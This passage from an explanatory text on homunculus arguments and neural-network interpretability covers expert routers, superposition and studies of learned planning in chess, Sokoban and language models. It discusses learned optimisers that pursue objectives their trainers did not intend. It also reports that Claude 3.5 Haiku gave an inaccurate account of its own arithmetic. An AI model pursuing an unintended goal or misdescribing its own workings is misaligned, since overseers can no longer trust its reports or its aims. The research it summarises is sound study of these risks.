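The experiment shows that this sort of control is possible, but gives little evidence about how it arises. The researchers set the parameters by hand, and think they probably fitted them too closely to the sentence patterns in the tests. Some of the control also comes from outside the network, since a full stop directly switches on the suppression neuron, and the word "a", unlike "the", directly switches on the novelty neuron. The network can't search its memories unprompted, and it has no way to represent who did what to whom, as in "a man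 bit his dog".

Van Gils and colleagues accept that their network has a dedicated control structure with some central power over the rest. But its four neurons achieve nothing alone, because detecting novelty and ambiguity depends mostly on their connections to the memory pools. They don't expect to find single neurons with these functions in a brain, and treat each model neuron as a stand-in for a distributed network.

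### A gate in a modern network

Many large language models contain a related kind of gate. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers have several small networks, called experts, instead of one perceptron. A *router* scores the experts for each token and determines how much each contributes.

Suppose the token's vector is (1, 0.5), and training has given the router the vector (1, 2) for expert A and (0, 2) for expert B. The router multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives expert A a score of 1 + 1 = 2.0 and expert B a score of 0 + 1 = 1.0. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

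$$w_A = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{1.0}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39+2.72} \approx 0.73, \qquad w_B \approx 0.27$$

A router might multiply expert A's output by 0.73 and expert B's by 0.27. If A would add 4 to a number in the token's residual stream and B would subtract 2, the layer adds 0.73 × 4 − 0.27 × 2, or about 2.4. Large models usually have many experts in a layer and run only the few that the router scores highest, so the router also determines which weights the model uses for each token.

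The router selects an expert without understanding what the experts do. It has no description of them, and it doesn't run the experts to compare their results. It has two stored vectors, which training adjusted toward values that produced smaller errors. Its job is simple enough for Dennett's last worker, who only has to pick the larger of two numbers.

Like expert routing, attention uses softmax to turn its scores for the tokens into weights. Expert routing selects which calculation to perform, and attention selects where information comes from. Both are real forms of selection, but engineers can write down every step, so neither needs a homunculus.

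Routers are weak candidates for a central controller. A router works on one token at one layer, and other layers have their own routers. It has some access to what other parts represent, because earlier layers have written to the vector it reads, but it reduces that vector to a few scores.

That vector also limits what the example can prove, because the router's output depends on it completely. Whatever earlier layers wrote to the vector therefore helps to determine which expert runs. A railway switch directs trains, but a full explanation of why a train went to Leeds has to include what set the switch. Similarly, if an earlier part of the network had worked out a plan, the routers could be helping to carry it out. Explaining the router mechanically removes the need for an agent at that step, but the source of its input still has to be explained.

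### Whether person-words fit the parts

The philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett argued in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) that it is a conceptual mistake to apply words for what people do, such as "selects" and "decides", to brains or parts of brains. They call this the *mereological fallacy*, from the Greek for "part".

Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and The Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, uses the word "information" to explain the mistake. A filing cabinet contains information because people put statements in it and can read them. A tree trunk contains information about past winters in a different sense, because somebody who knows how winters affect tree rings can draw conclusions from them, though the tree draws none. According to Timpson, cells in the visual cortex contain information in the same sense as the tree. A scientist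 with the right equipment can work out from their activity what is in front of the eyes, but the brain cannot make that inference. Using the information in a person's brain to explain how they know something therefore seems to require a little reader inside.

Dennett replied that he never gave the parts the full abilities of a person. A part has only a weakened version of the ability, its own parts have a weaker version still, and the explanation depends on their being weaker. This reply is good when someone can say what the weakened version consists of. For example, "the router selects expert A" means that the router gives expert A a weight of 0.73, and replacing "selects" with the arithmetic would not weaken the explanation. Timpson allows this kind of use, and does not object to describing nerve activity as a flow of information if the speaker knows the limits of the analogy.

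The router's scores also don't need another component to interpret them, because the network uses them only to multiply the experts' outputs within the layer.

Bennett and Hacker's criticism holds against claims that nobody can translate into a description of what the part computes. If a researcher says that a brain area or a group of units "decides what matters" but can't say what it computes, the explanation depends on the word "decides". The criticism is therefore a useful check on explanations, but it doesn't show that the parts can't carry out control.

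### Whether something is left over at the bottom

In *Reductionism ad absurdum* (2017), Lance Nizami goes further and argues that the reduction can't succeed at all. One of his arguments is that if an agent controls two functions but contains a smaller agent that controls one of them, the outer agent really controls only the other. The same is true at every level, so even the top agent controls just one function, and Nizami concludes that the idea of a single controller fails.

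A defender of Attneave can accept almost all of this. The outer agent has its abilities because of what it contains, so giving a function to a smaller agent inside it doesn't take that function away from the whole. In the same way, a company with an accounts department does its own accounts, even if the managing director never opens the books. The theory was meant to show that no single agent at the top does everything.

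Nizami also objects that neurons can't sit inside other neurons. That is true, but Dennett's boxes are tasks on a flow chart, and one task can be part of another without one piece of tissue being inside another. Nizami further objects that a homunculus is by definition as capable as the agent it explains. That definition assumes what is in dispute, because Attneave and Dennett deny that an inner agent has to be as capable as the whole.

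Nizami also finds it odd that Dennett puts the simplest homunculi nearest the brain and the cleverer ones near the eye, when most physiologists expect processing to become more sophisticated from the eye to the brain. *Pandemonium* suggests that this order could work because each layer refines the representation, so whatever uses it last can be very simple, like the demon that compares three numbers.

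The hardest objection comes from Nizami, who argues that even a homunculus that only says yes or no is making a decision, and deciding is something whole people do. He draws on the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who argued in 1980 that nobody knows how to reduce *intentional* states, meaning states directed at or about something, to non-intentional ones. Making the agents smaller would then only give smaller pieces of intentionality. John Searle makes the related point that a computer is just an electronic circuit without somebody to interpret what it does.

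Whether this reduction succeeds depends on what it is supposed to explain. A circuit that compares two numbers determines which of two wires carries a current, whether or not anyone regards the currents as numbers. A chain of such circuits can make a chess program move its queen, and the move is then completely explained. The reduction can therefore fully explain how behaviour is selected and coordinated. The circuit diagram doesn't settle what makes a state in the machine *about* a queen, or whether there is any experience in it. Dennett thought the same method would eventually answer those questions too, but his critics have good grounds for saying that he hadn't shown it.

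Nizami proposes treating comparing, deciding and thinking as abilities that emerge from enormous numbers of neurons, which would make homunculi irrelevant. His proposal resembles the view of McClelland and his colleagues, but they build networks to show how an ability arises, while Nizami suggests that true emergence may be impossible to comprehend. He compares the mind to the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose gears predicted the positions of the planets and would have been useless separately. But people explain that device by what each gear contributes, so a part can have a function in the whole even if it is useless alone.

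In 1986 Dennett raised a different doubt about his scheme, writing that a pyramid of homunculi with a planned task at every level builds too much intelligence into the design of the lower levels. Natural systems may instead depend on much apparently wasteful activity that has no purpose at first. The system later recruits this activity for a small role, or for different roles on different occasions. This doubt matters more for trained networks than the worry about intentionality does. The router is easy to name because engineers put it into the model to do a particular job. Most of the other units have no assigned job, and they may not divide into parts whose work can be described in a word such as "find" or "compare".

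## The view that training can build a planner, and the tests of it

Unlike the routers that engineers deliberately put into language models, a planner could arise in a network without anyone intending it, if training favoured weights that carry out planning. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that this can happen in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. They call a trained network that also fits this definition a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser.

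This definition depends on what happens inside the system, so good results aren't enough to meet it. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; its designer did. Similarly, a network might play chess well because training found good habits for it, or because the network itself searches for good moves.

### Why training might favour search

Training keeps whatever weights produce good results, so it builds a planner only if planning works better than habits would. Hubinger and colleagues think it often will in varied environments, because a search can look for the best action in the current situation, while a habit is fixed in advance and has to suit every situation where the network will use it.

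They illustrate this with a simple model. Training has a total amount $P$ of optimisation to spend, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of options that remain. The environment contains $N$ situations, and each one needs completely different behaviour. Producing a network that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself costs $f(x)$, and training divides what is left among the $N$ situations as ready-made habits. The total optimisation for each situation is then

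$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose that $P$ is 100 and $f(x)$ is $x^2$ (both are illustrative).

| Search ability $x$ | Total with 2 situations | Total with 20 situations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5 |
| 1 | 50.5 | 5.95 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

Training does best by devoting almost all resources to habits when there are two situations, and all of them to the ability to search when there are twenty.

Search can also be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. A list of every turn in a long maze takes a lot of space, while a general procedure for finding a path is short and also works in other mazes. Training tends to favour simpler solutions, so it might produce the procedure even if the network is trained on only one maze.

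The model's most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs completely different behaviour. When situations resemble each other, one habit can work in many of them, and search loses much of its advantage. Training also changes weights in small steps, most of which have to improve the results, and half a search procedure may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this obstacle. They expect learned optimisers to be more likely in networks that can store intermediate results, such as *recurrent* networks, which feed their earlier activity back into later steps.

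If training produces a learned optimiser, its objective might not be the one its trainers intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. A network that aimed for red things would earn just as much reward in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

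### Many influences instead of one objective

Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and others proposed a rival account, *shard theory*, in 2022. They hold that reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, in contexts like the one where they were active, rather than giving the network an objective. Over time, the network develops many learned influences, or "shards", each active in some contexts and pushing behaviour in its own direction.

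In the maze, such a network might acquire one pull towards red things and another towards doors. The two pulls always agree during training but conflict when the doors are blue, and the network's route then depends on which pull is stronger in that particular maze. It would then be a mistake to ask which objective the network "really" has.

The two accounts disagree less about whether a network can plan than about whether its plans serve a single objective. A network with many separate influences could still plan, with different influences favouring different plans at different times. Finding a planner would therefore support only part of Hubinger and colleagues' argument, because the learned optimiser they describe also evaluates its options against an objective.

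### How to tell planning from habit

The alternative to planning is a collection of *heuristics*, narrow rules that each give a good answer in some cases without working out what will happen next. A large enough collection can produce behaviour that looks very much like planning, so researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to tell the two apart.

If a network plans, it should represent future states or actions. Researchers test for this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the network's activity. However, a probe may also be able to predict what a network will do when the network acts only from habit. A good experiment therefore also trains a probe on the raw input or on an untrained network, and checks that the trained network's activity gives much better predictions.

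Altering the network's representation of the future should also change what it does now. Without this test, researchers can't rule out that the information is a by-product that no other part of the network uses.

Finally, extra computation should improve a planner's choice. A longer search can look further ahead or repair a bad plan, whereas running a fixed rule again usually does not improve the result.

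A network could pass all of these tests by working out a single plan and following it, but a learned optimiser has to search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes a *plan*, which is a sequence of future actions, from *search*, which generates several whole or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best.

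### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a search procedure written by programmers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network takes in a position and, in one pass through its 15 layers, gives a probability for every legal move. Without the search, it reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine its activity square by square.

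Many chess positions don't require much foresight. Jenner and colleagues therefore started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the chess network Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

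To test this, they ran Leela on each puzzle and on a copy with one small alteration, such as an extra piece. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, because a shallow rule would miss such changes. They then replaced Leela's activity on one square of the original board with its activity on the same square of the altered board and let the calculation continue, a method called *activation patching*.

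At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The first move's square and the altered square also have an effect, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, the one with the biggest effect in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

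Jenner and colleagues also found part of the route this information takes to the decision. One attention head in layer 12 often moves information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single one of this head's attention weights to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

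Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. A "knight head" attends to squares that a knight could reach. When the third move was a knight move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the knight heads from carrying information out of the square where the knight would land, and they did the same for bishops and rooks. This reduced the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, which suggests that Leela uses the heads matching a piece to work out what it could do after a future move.

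A probe also identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Leela therefore represents a future move, and that representation affects which move it chooses now. The experiment doesn't test the effect of extra computation, since a single pass has a fixed length. It also examines only one line of play, so it can't show whether Leela compares several. The results were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, and some of the mechanism may be specialised for sacrifices.

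A network may also look ahead without the result determining its final move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors (general leanings towards some moves over others) override look-ahead in a chess-playing network.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues used *model-free* reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to play it. This method rewards good results but doesn't build in a model of what each move will do. The network has three layers, which run three times before every move. Its activity forms a stack of grids, called channels, that line up with the squares of the game.

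Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some levels the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked.

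To find out whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success when the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random patterns of similar size.

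| Layer altered | Player took the long route | With random patterns | Box took the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns had some effect, presumably because disturbing the activity on the short route can make the network avoid that route. The patterns from the probes worked much better, especially in the third layer.

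This network also benefits from extra computation. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, the plans in the network's activity became steadily more accurate. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six such steps raised the success rate of a network of the same design by 4.7 per cent. On levels that this network solved only with the extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box into place about four steps too early.

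The network also learned to gain more time to plan. At the start of a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces the reward. Giving the network six steps of thinking time without this penalty removed about three quarters of these early circles. The plan also changed faster during the circles than during other steps at the same stage of a level, so most of them don't seem to be accidents.

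In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network gave a value to each plan, and no mechanism for choosing between plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't search, but changed their minds after examining the weights more closely.

### How the Sokoban network builds and chooses a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that individual channels already contain the plan, so a probe wasn't necessary. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means the network will push a box right from that square. They counted 59 of these *path channels* among the network's 96 channels.

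The weights between the channels extend a plan one square at a time. Suppose a box is on the first square of a corridor and its target is on the fifth. Activity in the "box right" channel begins next to both, on squares 1 and 4. One set of weights copies it forwards, from square 1 to square 2, and another copies it backwards, from square 4 to square 3. The two segments now join up, and the network has a complete route. (The corridor is a simplified illustration, but the weights do work in both directions.)

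Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights also copy. If a promising path ends at a wall, the negative value spreads back along the path and erases it, which leaves room for another path. The weights thus contain part of a model of the game, although the training method didn't supply one.

When two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions inhibit each other until the most active one wins. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route won within a couple of steps, but when they set the weights between the two competing channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The same kind of inhibition could replace the decision demon in *Pandemonium*.

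The researchers conclude that the network is a learned optimiser, and that it settles whether such networks exist. It clearly forms alternative plans, removes ones that fail and selects among the rest. It is less clear whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which also requires an explicit objective. The nearest thing to an objective in the network is the strength of activity along a path, which rises near targets and falls near obstacles. But this strength doesn't depend on the path's length, even though the training reward penalised every step. The network usually takes shorter paths only because they join up first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take a longer one.

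So "planner" seems a safe description and "learned optimiser" a defensible one. The preference for short paths is also the kind of thing one would expect from Turner and Pope's account, because it is a by-product of how the network builds paths and not part of any score it calculates.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model produces one token at a time, so it could write rhyming verse without any plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes *improvising*, in which the model looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, from *planning*, in which it chooses the last word in advance and then picks the earlier words to fit.

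Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a method that traces how internal features affect the output, they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

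When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" at the line break, the model moved towards "habit" and changed the middle of the line to suit the new ending. They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light," adding "green" gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, changes to these features had an effect only when made at the line break.

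This is good evidence of a plan, though the plan is very short. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Features for two candidate words were active together, which looks like the beginning of a search. But nobody showed that the model works out the line each word would lead to and compares those lines.

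Studies of other language models in 2026 found mixed evidence of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 openly available models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) examined Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and counted something as a plan only if it both caused a later word and shaped the words leading up to it. Models that met this standard represented a coming word such as "accountant" early enough to write "an" instead of "a" before it, and this ability increased with size. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

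*Where's the Plan?* (2026), by Nicole Ma and Nick Rui, shows why it matters to alter a representation as well as read it. In all three model families they tested, Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, where a planner might keep it, and the signal got stronger with model size. But when they replaced the activity there, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on it. A planning claim that rests only on a probe is therefore weak, particularly for small models.

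These studies mostly used models much smaller or older than the leading systems of 2026, and they looked for plans in hidden activity. A reasoning model, which writes out long workings before it answers, can also write down a plan and read it back, which *What's the plan?* calls *explicit* planning. The extra text gives the model more computation, which often improves its answers, but working step by step doesn't show that the model judges its options by an objective of its own. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

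### Arithmetic by many heuristics

Some of the best evidence against a general planner comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that language models, unlike children, don't learn a single procedure for adding any two numbers.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" studied short problems such as "226 − 68 =" in four language models, mainly Llama3-8B. It identified the parts of the model that mattered by patching in activity from other problems. When the activity of everything else was replaced with its average, these parts still accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. Most of the calculation took place in the multilayer perceptrons of the middle and later layers, where about 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent of each layer's units, were enough.

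Many of these units follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more likely outputs. Others respond when one of the numbers in the problem falls within a certain range. No single rule produces an answer such as 158, but several each support it a little, and together they make it the most likely output. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important units to at least one such rule. They call this combination of rules a *bag of heuristics*, and found that it was already the main mechanism early in training.

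Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the total is near 92, while another computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number that best fits both is 95. When they asked the model how it got this answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's account of how it works is therefore poor evidence about whether it plans.

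The arithmetic results show that correct answers to thousands of different problems don't require one general procedure. They are weaker evidence about whether planning is rare, because a sum has only one right answer and no sequence of actions to consider, so planning would help little. In Sokoban, each level is new and a bad push can't be undone. Hubinger and colleagues expected training to favour search in this kind of environment.

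Chess is somewhere in between. Jenner and colleagues point to earlier evidence that networks with residual streams tend to add up the results of many shallow calculations, which would suit a large collection of heuristics. They had to search for difficult puzzles to find clear signs of look-ahead, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes but adds numbers using heuristics. Training seems to have produced different methods for different tasks, so classifying the whole model as a planner or as a bag of heuristics would be a mistake.

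### Why a planner doesn't need a homunculus

The Sokoban network can be called a planner even though its plan is spread over 59 channels and no part of it oversees the planning, because planning is a procedure that many parts can carry out together. For example, each village in a region could keep a sign showing its distance from the sea. To work out its number, a village adds the number on each neighbour's sign to the distance to that neighbour, and keeps the smallest total. Once the signs stop changing, a traveller can find the shortest route to the sea by always going to the neighbour that gave the smallest total. The villages have worked out the route together, although each knows only its own number and its neighbours' numbers.

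The path channels play a similar part in the Sokoban network. Taufeeque and colleagues cleared the channels' memory of earlier steps and measured how many fewer levels the network solved. Clearing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Clearing a random 37 of them cut it by 41.3 per cent, while clearing the network's 37 non-path channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The plan is thus in a particular set of channels, but it doesn't depend on any one of them as it would on a central controller.

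Hubinger and colleagues use the term "learned optimiser" for a whole network that runs a certain kind of algorithm, and they anticipated the misunderstanding that it is a smaller agent inside the network. Finding one therefore doesn't restart the homunculus regress. The parts of the Sokoban network copy a value to the next square, mark an obstacle or inhibit a competitor, and none of them can solve a level. This is the kind of explanation Dennett asked for, except that researchers found the simple parts by studying a trained network instead of designing them.

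The explanation is more complete for Sokoban than for the other cases. Jenner and colleagues can name some of the attention heads that Leela uses to look ahead, but they can't yet describe the algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues can change the word the model plans to end a line with, but they can't fully explain how the model selects it. In both cases, researchers have good evidence that the network plans but still have to explain how.

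## Whether the cause of a behaviour is spread out or concentrated

The Sokoban network's plan takes up 59 channels, which is concentrated compared with the whole network but spread out compared with a single unit. Other networks are more extreme. Removing one weight can ruin a language model that has billions of them, yet removing a whole attention layer sometimes does little harm, because later layers make up for the loss. Such results are a poor measure of how centralised a network is, because a single unit is often the wrong thing to look at and a part can be essential without directing anything.

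### How a network stores more features than it has units

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a text being in French. Networks seem to represent many features as *directions*, which are fixed patterns of activity across units. If the direction for French in a layer of two units is (0.6, 0.8), a French text adds 0.6 to the first unit and 0.8 to the second. A later part of the network can read the feature by multiplying each unit's activity by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. This calculation is called a dot product, and here it gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.

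A network can store more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to pass five features through two units and then recover them. Reading one feature picks up nothing from another only if their directions are at right angles, and two units have room for only two such directions. When the features were active most of the time, a network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions like the points of a regular pentagon.

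In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions 144 degrees apart. Reading one feature therefore picks up some of the others. The network reduces this interference by adding a negative number, the *bias*, to each reading and replacing any result below zero with zero. The table uses a bias of −0.31, which cancels the overlap between neighbours.

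| Feature | Reading when only 0° is active | Reading when 0° and 144° are active |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 − 0.31 = 0.69 | 1.00 − 0.81 − 0.31 is negative, so 0 |
| 72° | 0.31 − 0.31 = 0 | 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31 |
| 144° | −0.81 − 0.31 is negative, so 0 | −0.81 + 1.00 − 0.31 is negative, so 0 |
| 216° | −0.81 − 0.31 is negative, so 0 | −0.81 + 0.31 − 0.31 is negative, so 0 |
| 288° | 0.31 − 0.31 = 0 | 0.31 − 0.81 − 0.31 is negative, so 0 |

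When only one feature is active, the network recovers it, although its reading falls from 1 to 0.69. But when the features at 0 and 144 degrees are both active, their readings fall to zero, and the inactive feature between them gets a positive reading instead. The network reads neighbouring pairs correctly because each feature raises the other's reading. Five of the ten possible pairs are neighbours, and the network misreads the other five.

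The scheme works when features are *sparse*, meaning that each is rarely active. If each of the five is active a tenth of the time, independently of the others, 92 per cent of inputs have at most one active feature, and in fewer than 4 per cent the active features are a pair that the network misreads. If each is active half the time, only 19 per cent of inputs have at most one active feature.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an even smaller case, in which two features share one unit. One feature raises the unit's activity by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, so they cancel out if both are active. If each is active with probability $p$, the network misses both with probability $p^2$, an average of $2p^2$ errors per input. If it reserves the unit for one feature and ignores the other, it averages $p$ errors. Sharing therefore makes fewer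 errors whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.1$, for example, it averages 0.02 errors per input instead of 0.1. The cut-off at zero is essential because, without it, even the best reading captures only half of each feature's variation, however rare the features are.

Wider layers can hold many features with less interference. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use the standard geometric result that when features greatly outnumber the $m$ units of a layer, at least one pair must overlap by about $1/\sqrt{m}$ or more. This minimum is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that a toy network represents only some of the features when it is narrow and all of them when it is wide enough, and that the width needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once.

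It is less certain how far large language models depend on superposition. Liu and colleagues found signs of strong superposition in four families of open models, and the models' errors fell with width much as the researchers' toy model predicted. But Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis treats each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examines only the final stage, where the model turns its activity into a choice of token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes superposition in language models as a hypothesis, partly because units that respond to several unrelated things can also have other causes.

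If superposition is common, removing one unit is a poor way to find out what causes a behaviour. If the first unit in the pentagon lies along the 0-degree direction, removing it erases the feature at 0 degrees. Before the bias is added, it also weakens the features at 72 and 288 degrees by about 10 per cent, and those at 144 and 216 degrees by about 65 per cent. The change in behaviour would therefore reflect damage to all five features.

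### Units, directions and pathways

When people say something in a network is "distributed", they may mean that it is spread over many units, many directions or many causal pathways. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

A feature can be spread over thousands of units and still be one direction. A researcher can then strengthen or weaken it by adding or subtracting a single pattern, a technique called *steering*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a direction in the residual stream that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests, and other researchers have found directions for character traits.

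A feature can even be spread over several units just because of how the network's coordinates are set up. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two units that each represent one feature. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and a later layer can still separate them perfectly. The units look mixed, but there is no superposition. In the residual stream, no operation singles out individual units, so there is no particular reason for a feature to line up with one.

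Some features may need more than one direction. For example, language models appear to represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two directions to describe. Shi and colleagues report that replacing activity in this two-dimensional space changed the models' answers on some simple tasks. They add that researchers still dispute the interpretation, because a circle can also appear when a layer compresses several related one-dimensional features.

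Pathways are the routes by which a representation affects behaviour. Counting directions doesn't reveal the number of pathways, since many attention heads can read one direction and one head can read many. To find out, a researcher has to block the pathways separately and together. If blocking either of two pathways has little effect but blocking both destroys the behaviour, either pathway alone can produce it. If blocking each pathway removes part of the behaviour, both contribute to it.

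Superposition makes the pathways harder to trace. Suppose the incoming weights of a unit in a later layer match the direction of the feature at 0 degrees in the pentagon, because the unit needs to respond to that feature. Those weights also connect it to the features at 72 and 288 degrees with a strength of 0.31, although neither connection is useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and consider them a central obstacle to going from explaining one response to describing the circuits used across a whole model.

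A central controller could itself be a pattern over thousands of units, so evidence that a network spreads its features over many units is very weak evidence against one. Evidence that a behaviour depends on many separate pathways is stronger evidence against a central controller, because a controller needs some point in the network where its selection affects the rest.

### Grandmother cells

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about single neurons. A *grandmother cell* would be a neuron that represents only one familiar thing, such as a person's grandmother. In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that evidence of neurons with very selective responses makes such cells biologically plausible and casts doubt on distributed theories. Plaut and McClelland replied in their 2010 paper.

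Bowers allowed a grandmother cell to respond to more than one thing, so long as it "codes for" only one. In McClelland and Rumelhart's model of reading, for example, the unit for "blue" becomes partly active when the input is "blur", but it still stands for "blue". Plaut and McClelland object that this definition concerns where a network's knowledge is stored, whereas Bowers's evidence consists of recordings of activity. In the reading model, activity for the word "time" is spread over several letter units, but the knowledge that "time" is a word depends on the connections of one word unit, and without that unit the model no longer treats "time" as a word.

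The recordings also don't rule out that a neuron responds to things that weren't tested. Plaut and McClelland cite an experiment in which a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to just one of 27 faces. If the other neurons represent untested faces, that one may respond to some of those faces too. They also cite an estimate that each familiar object activates about two in every thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. The region has about a billion neurons, so around two million would help represent each object.

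Their most persuasive objection concerns things a person sees only once. Bowers could recognise a piece of toast at breakfast although he had never seen that piece before, so he can't already have had a neuron for it. A neuron for toast in general would help, but it couldn't distinguish types of bread or degrees of browning. Adding a neuron for each variety would still leave finer distinctions unexplained. And if the brain kept a neuron for every past piece of toast, recognising a new one would draw on many of those neurons at once, which is a distributed representation.

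Roy supports single-cell coding by citing an experiment in which patients controlled a picture with their thoughts. The researchers chose four neurons in each patient, each of which responded to a different image. They showed two of the images on top of each other and asked the patient to concentrate on one, while a computer made each image clearer or fainter according to the neurons' firing rates. The patients brought out the correct image in 596 of 864 trials. Roy concludes that each cell passes his test of being interpretable by itself.

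The experiment shows that researchers can *read* something useful from a single neuron, but the brain may not rely on that neuron alone, since many others could have carried the same information. Very selective neurons also don't count much against distributed models, because either theory can accommodate them. Plaut and McClelland report that networks tend to learn sparse codes for words and faces, where items that look similar need different responses. The same networks learn denser codes when similar inputs call for similar outputs.

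Work on artificial networks also suggests that the answer can differ from layer to layer. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, some units responded to one feature and others to several. In a transformer's perceptrons, each unit applies its own cut-off or a similar function, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites recent evidence that the wide hidden layers of these perceptrons are easier to interpret than the residual stream.

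### A vector that starts a task

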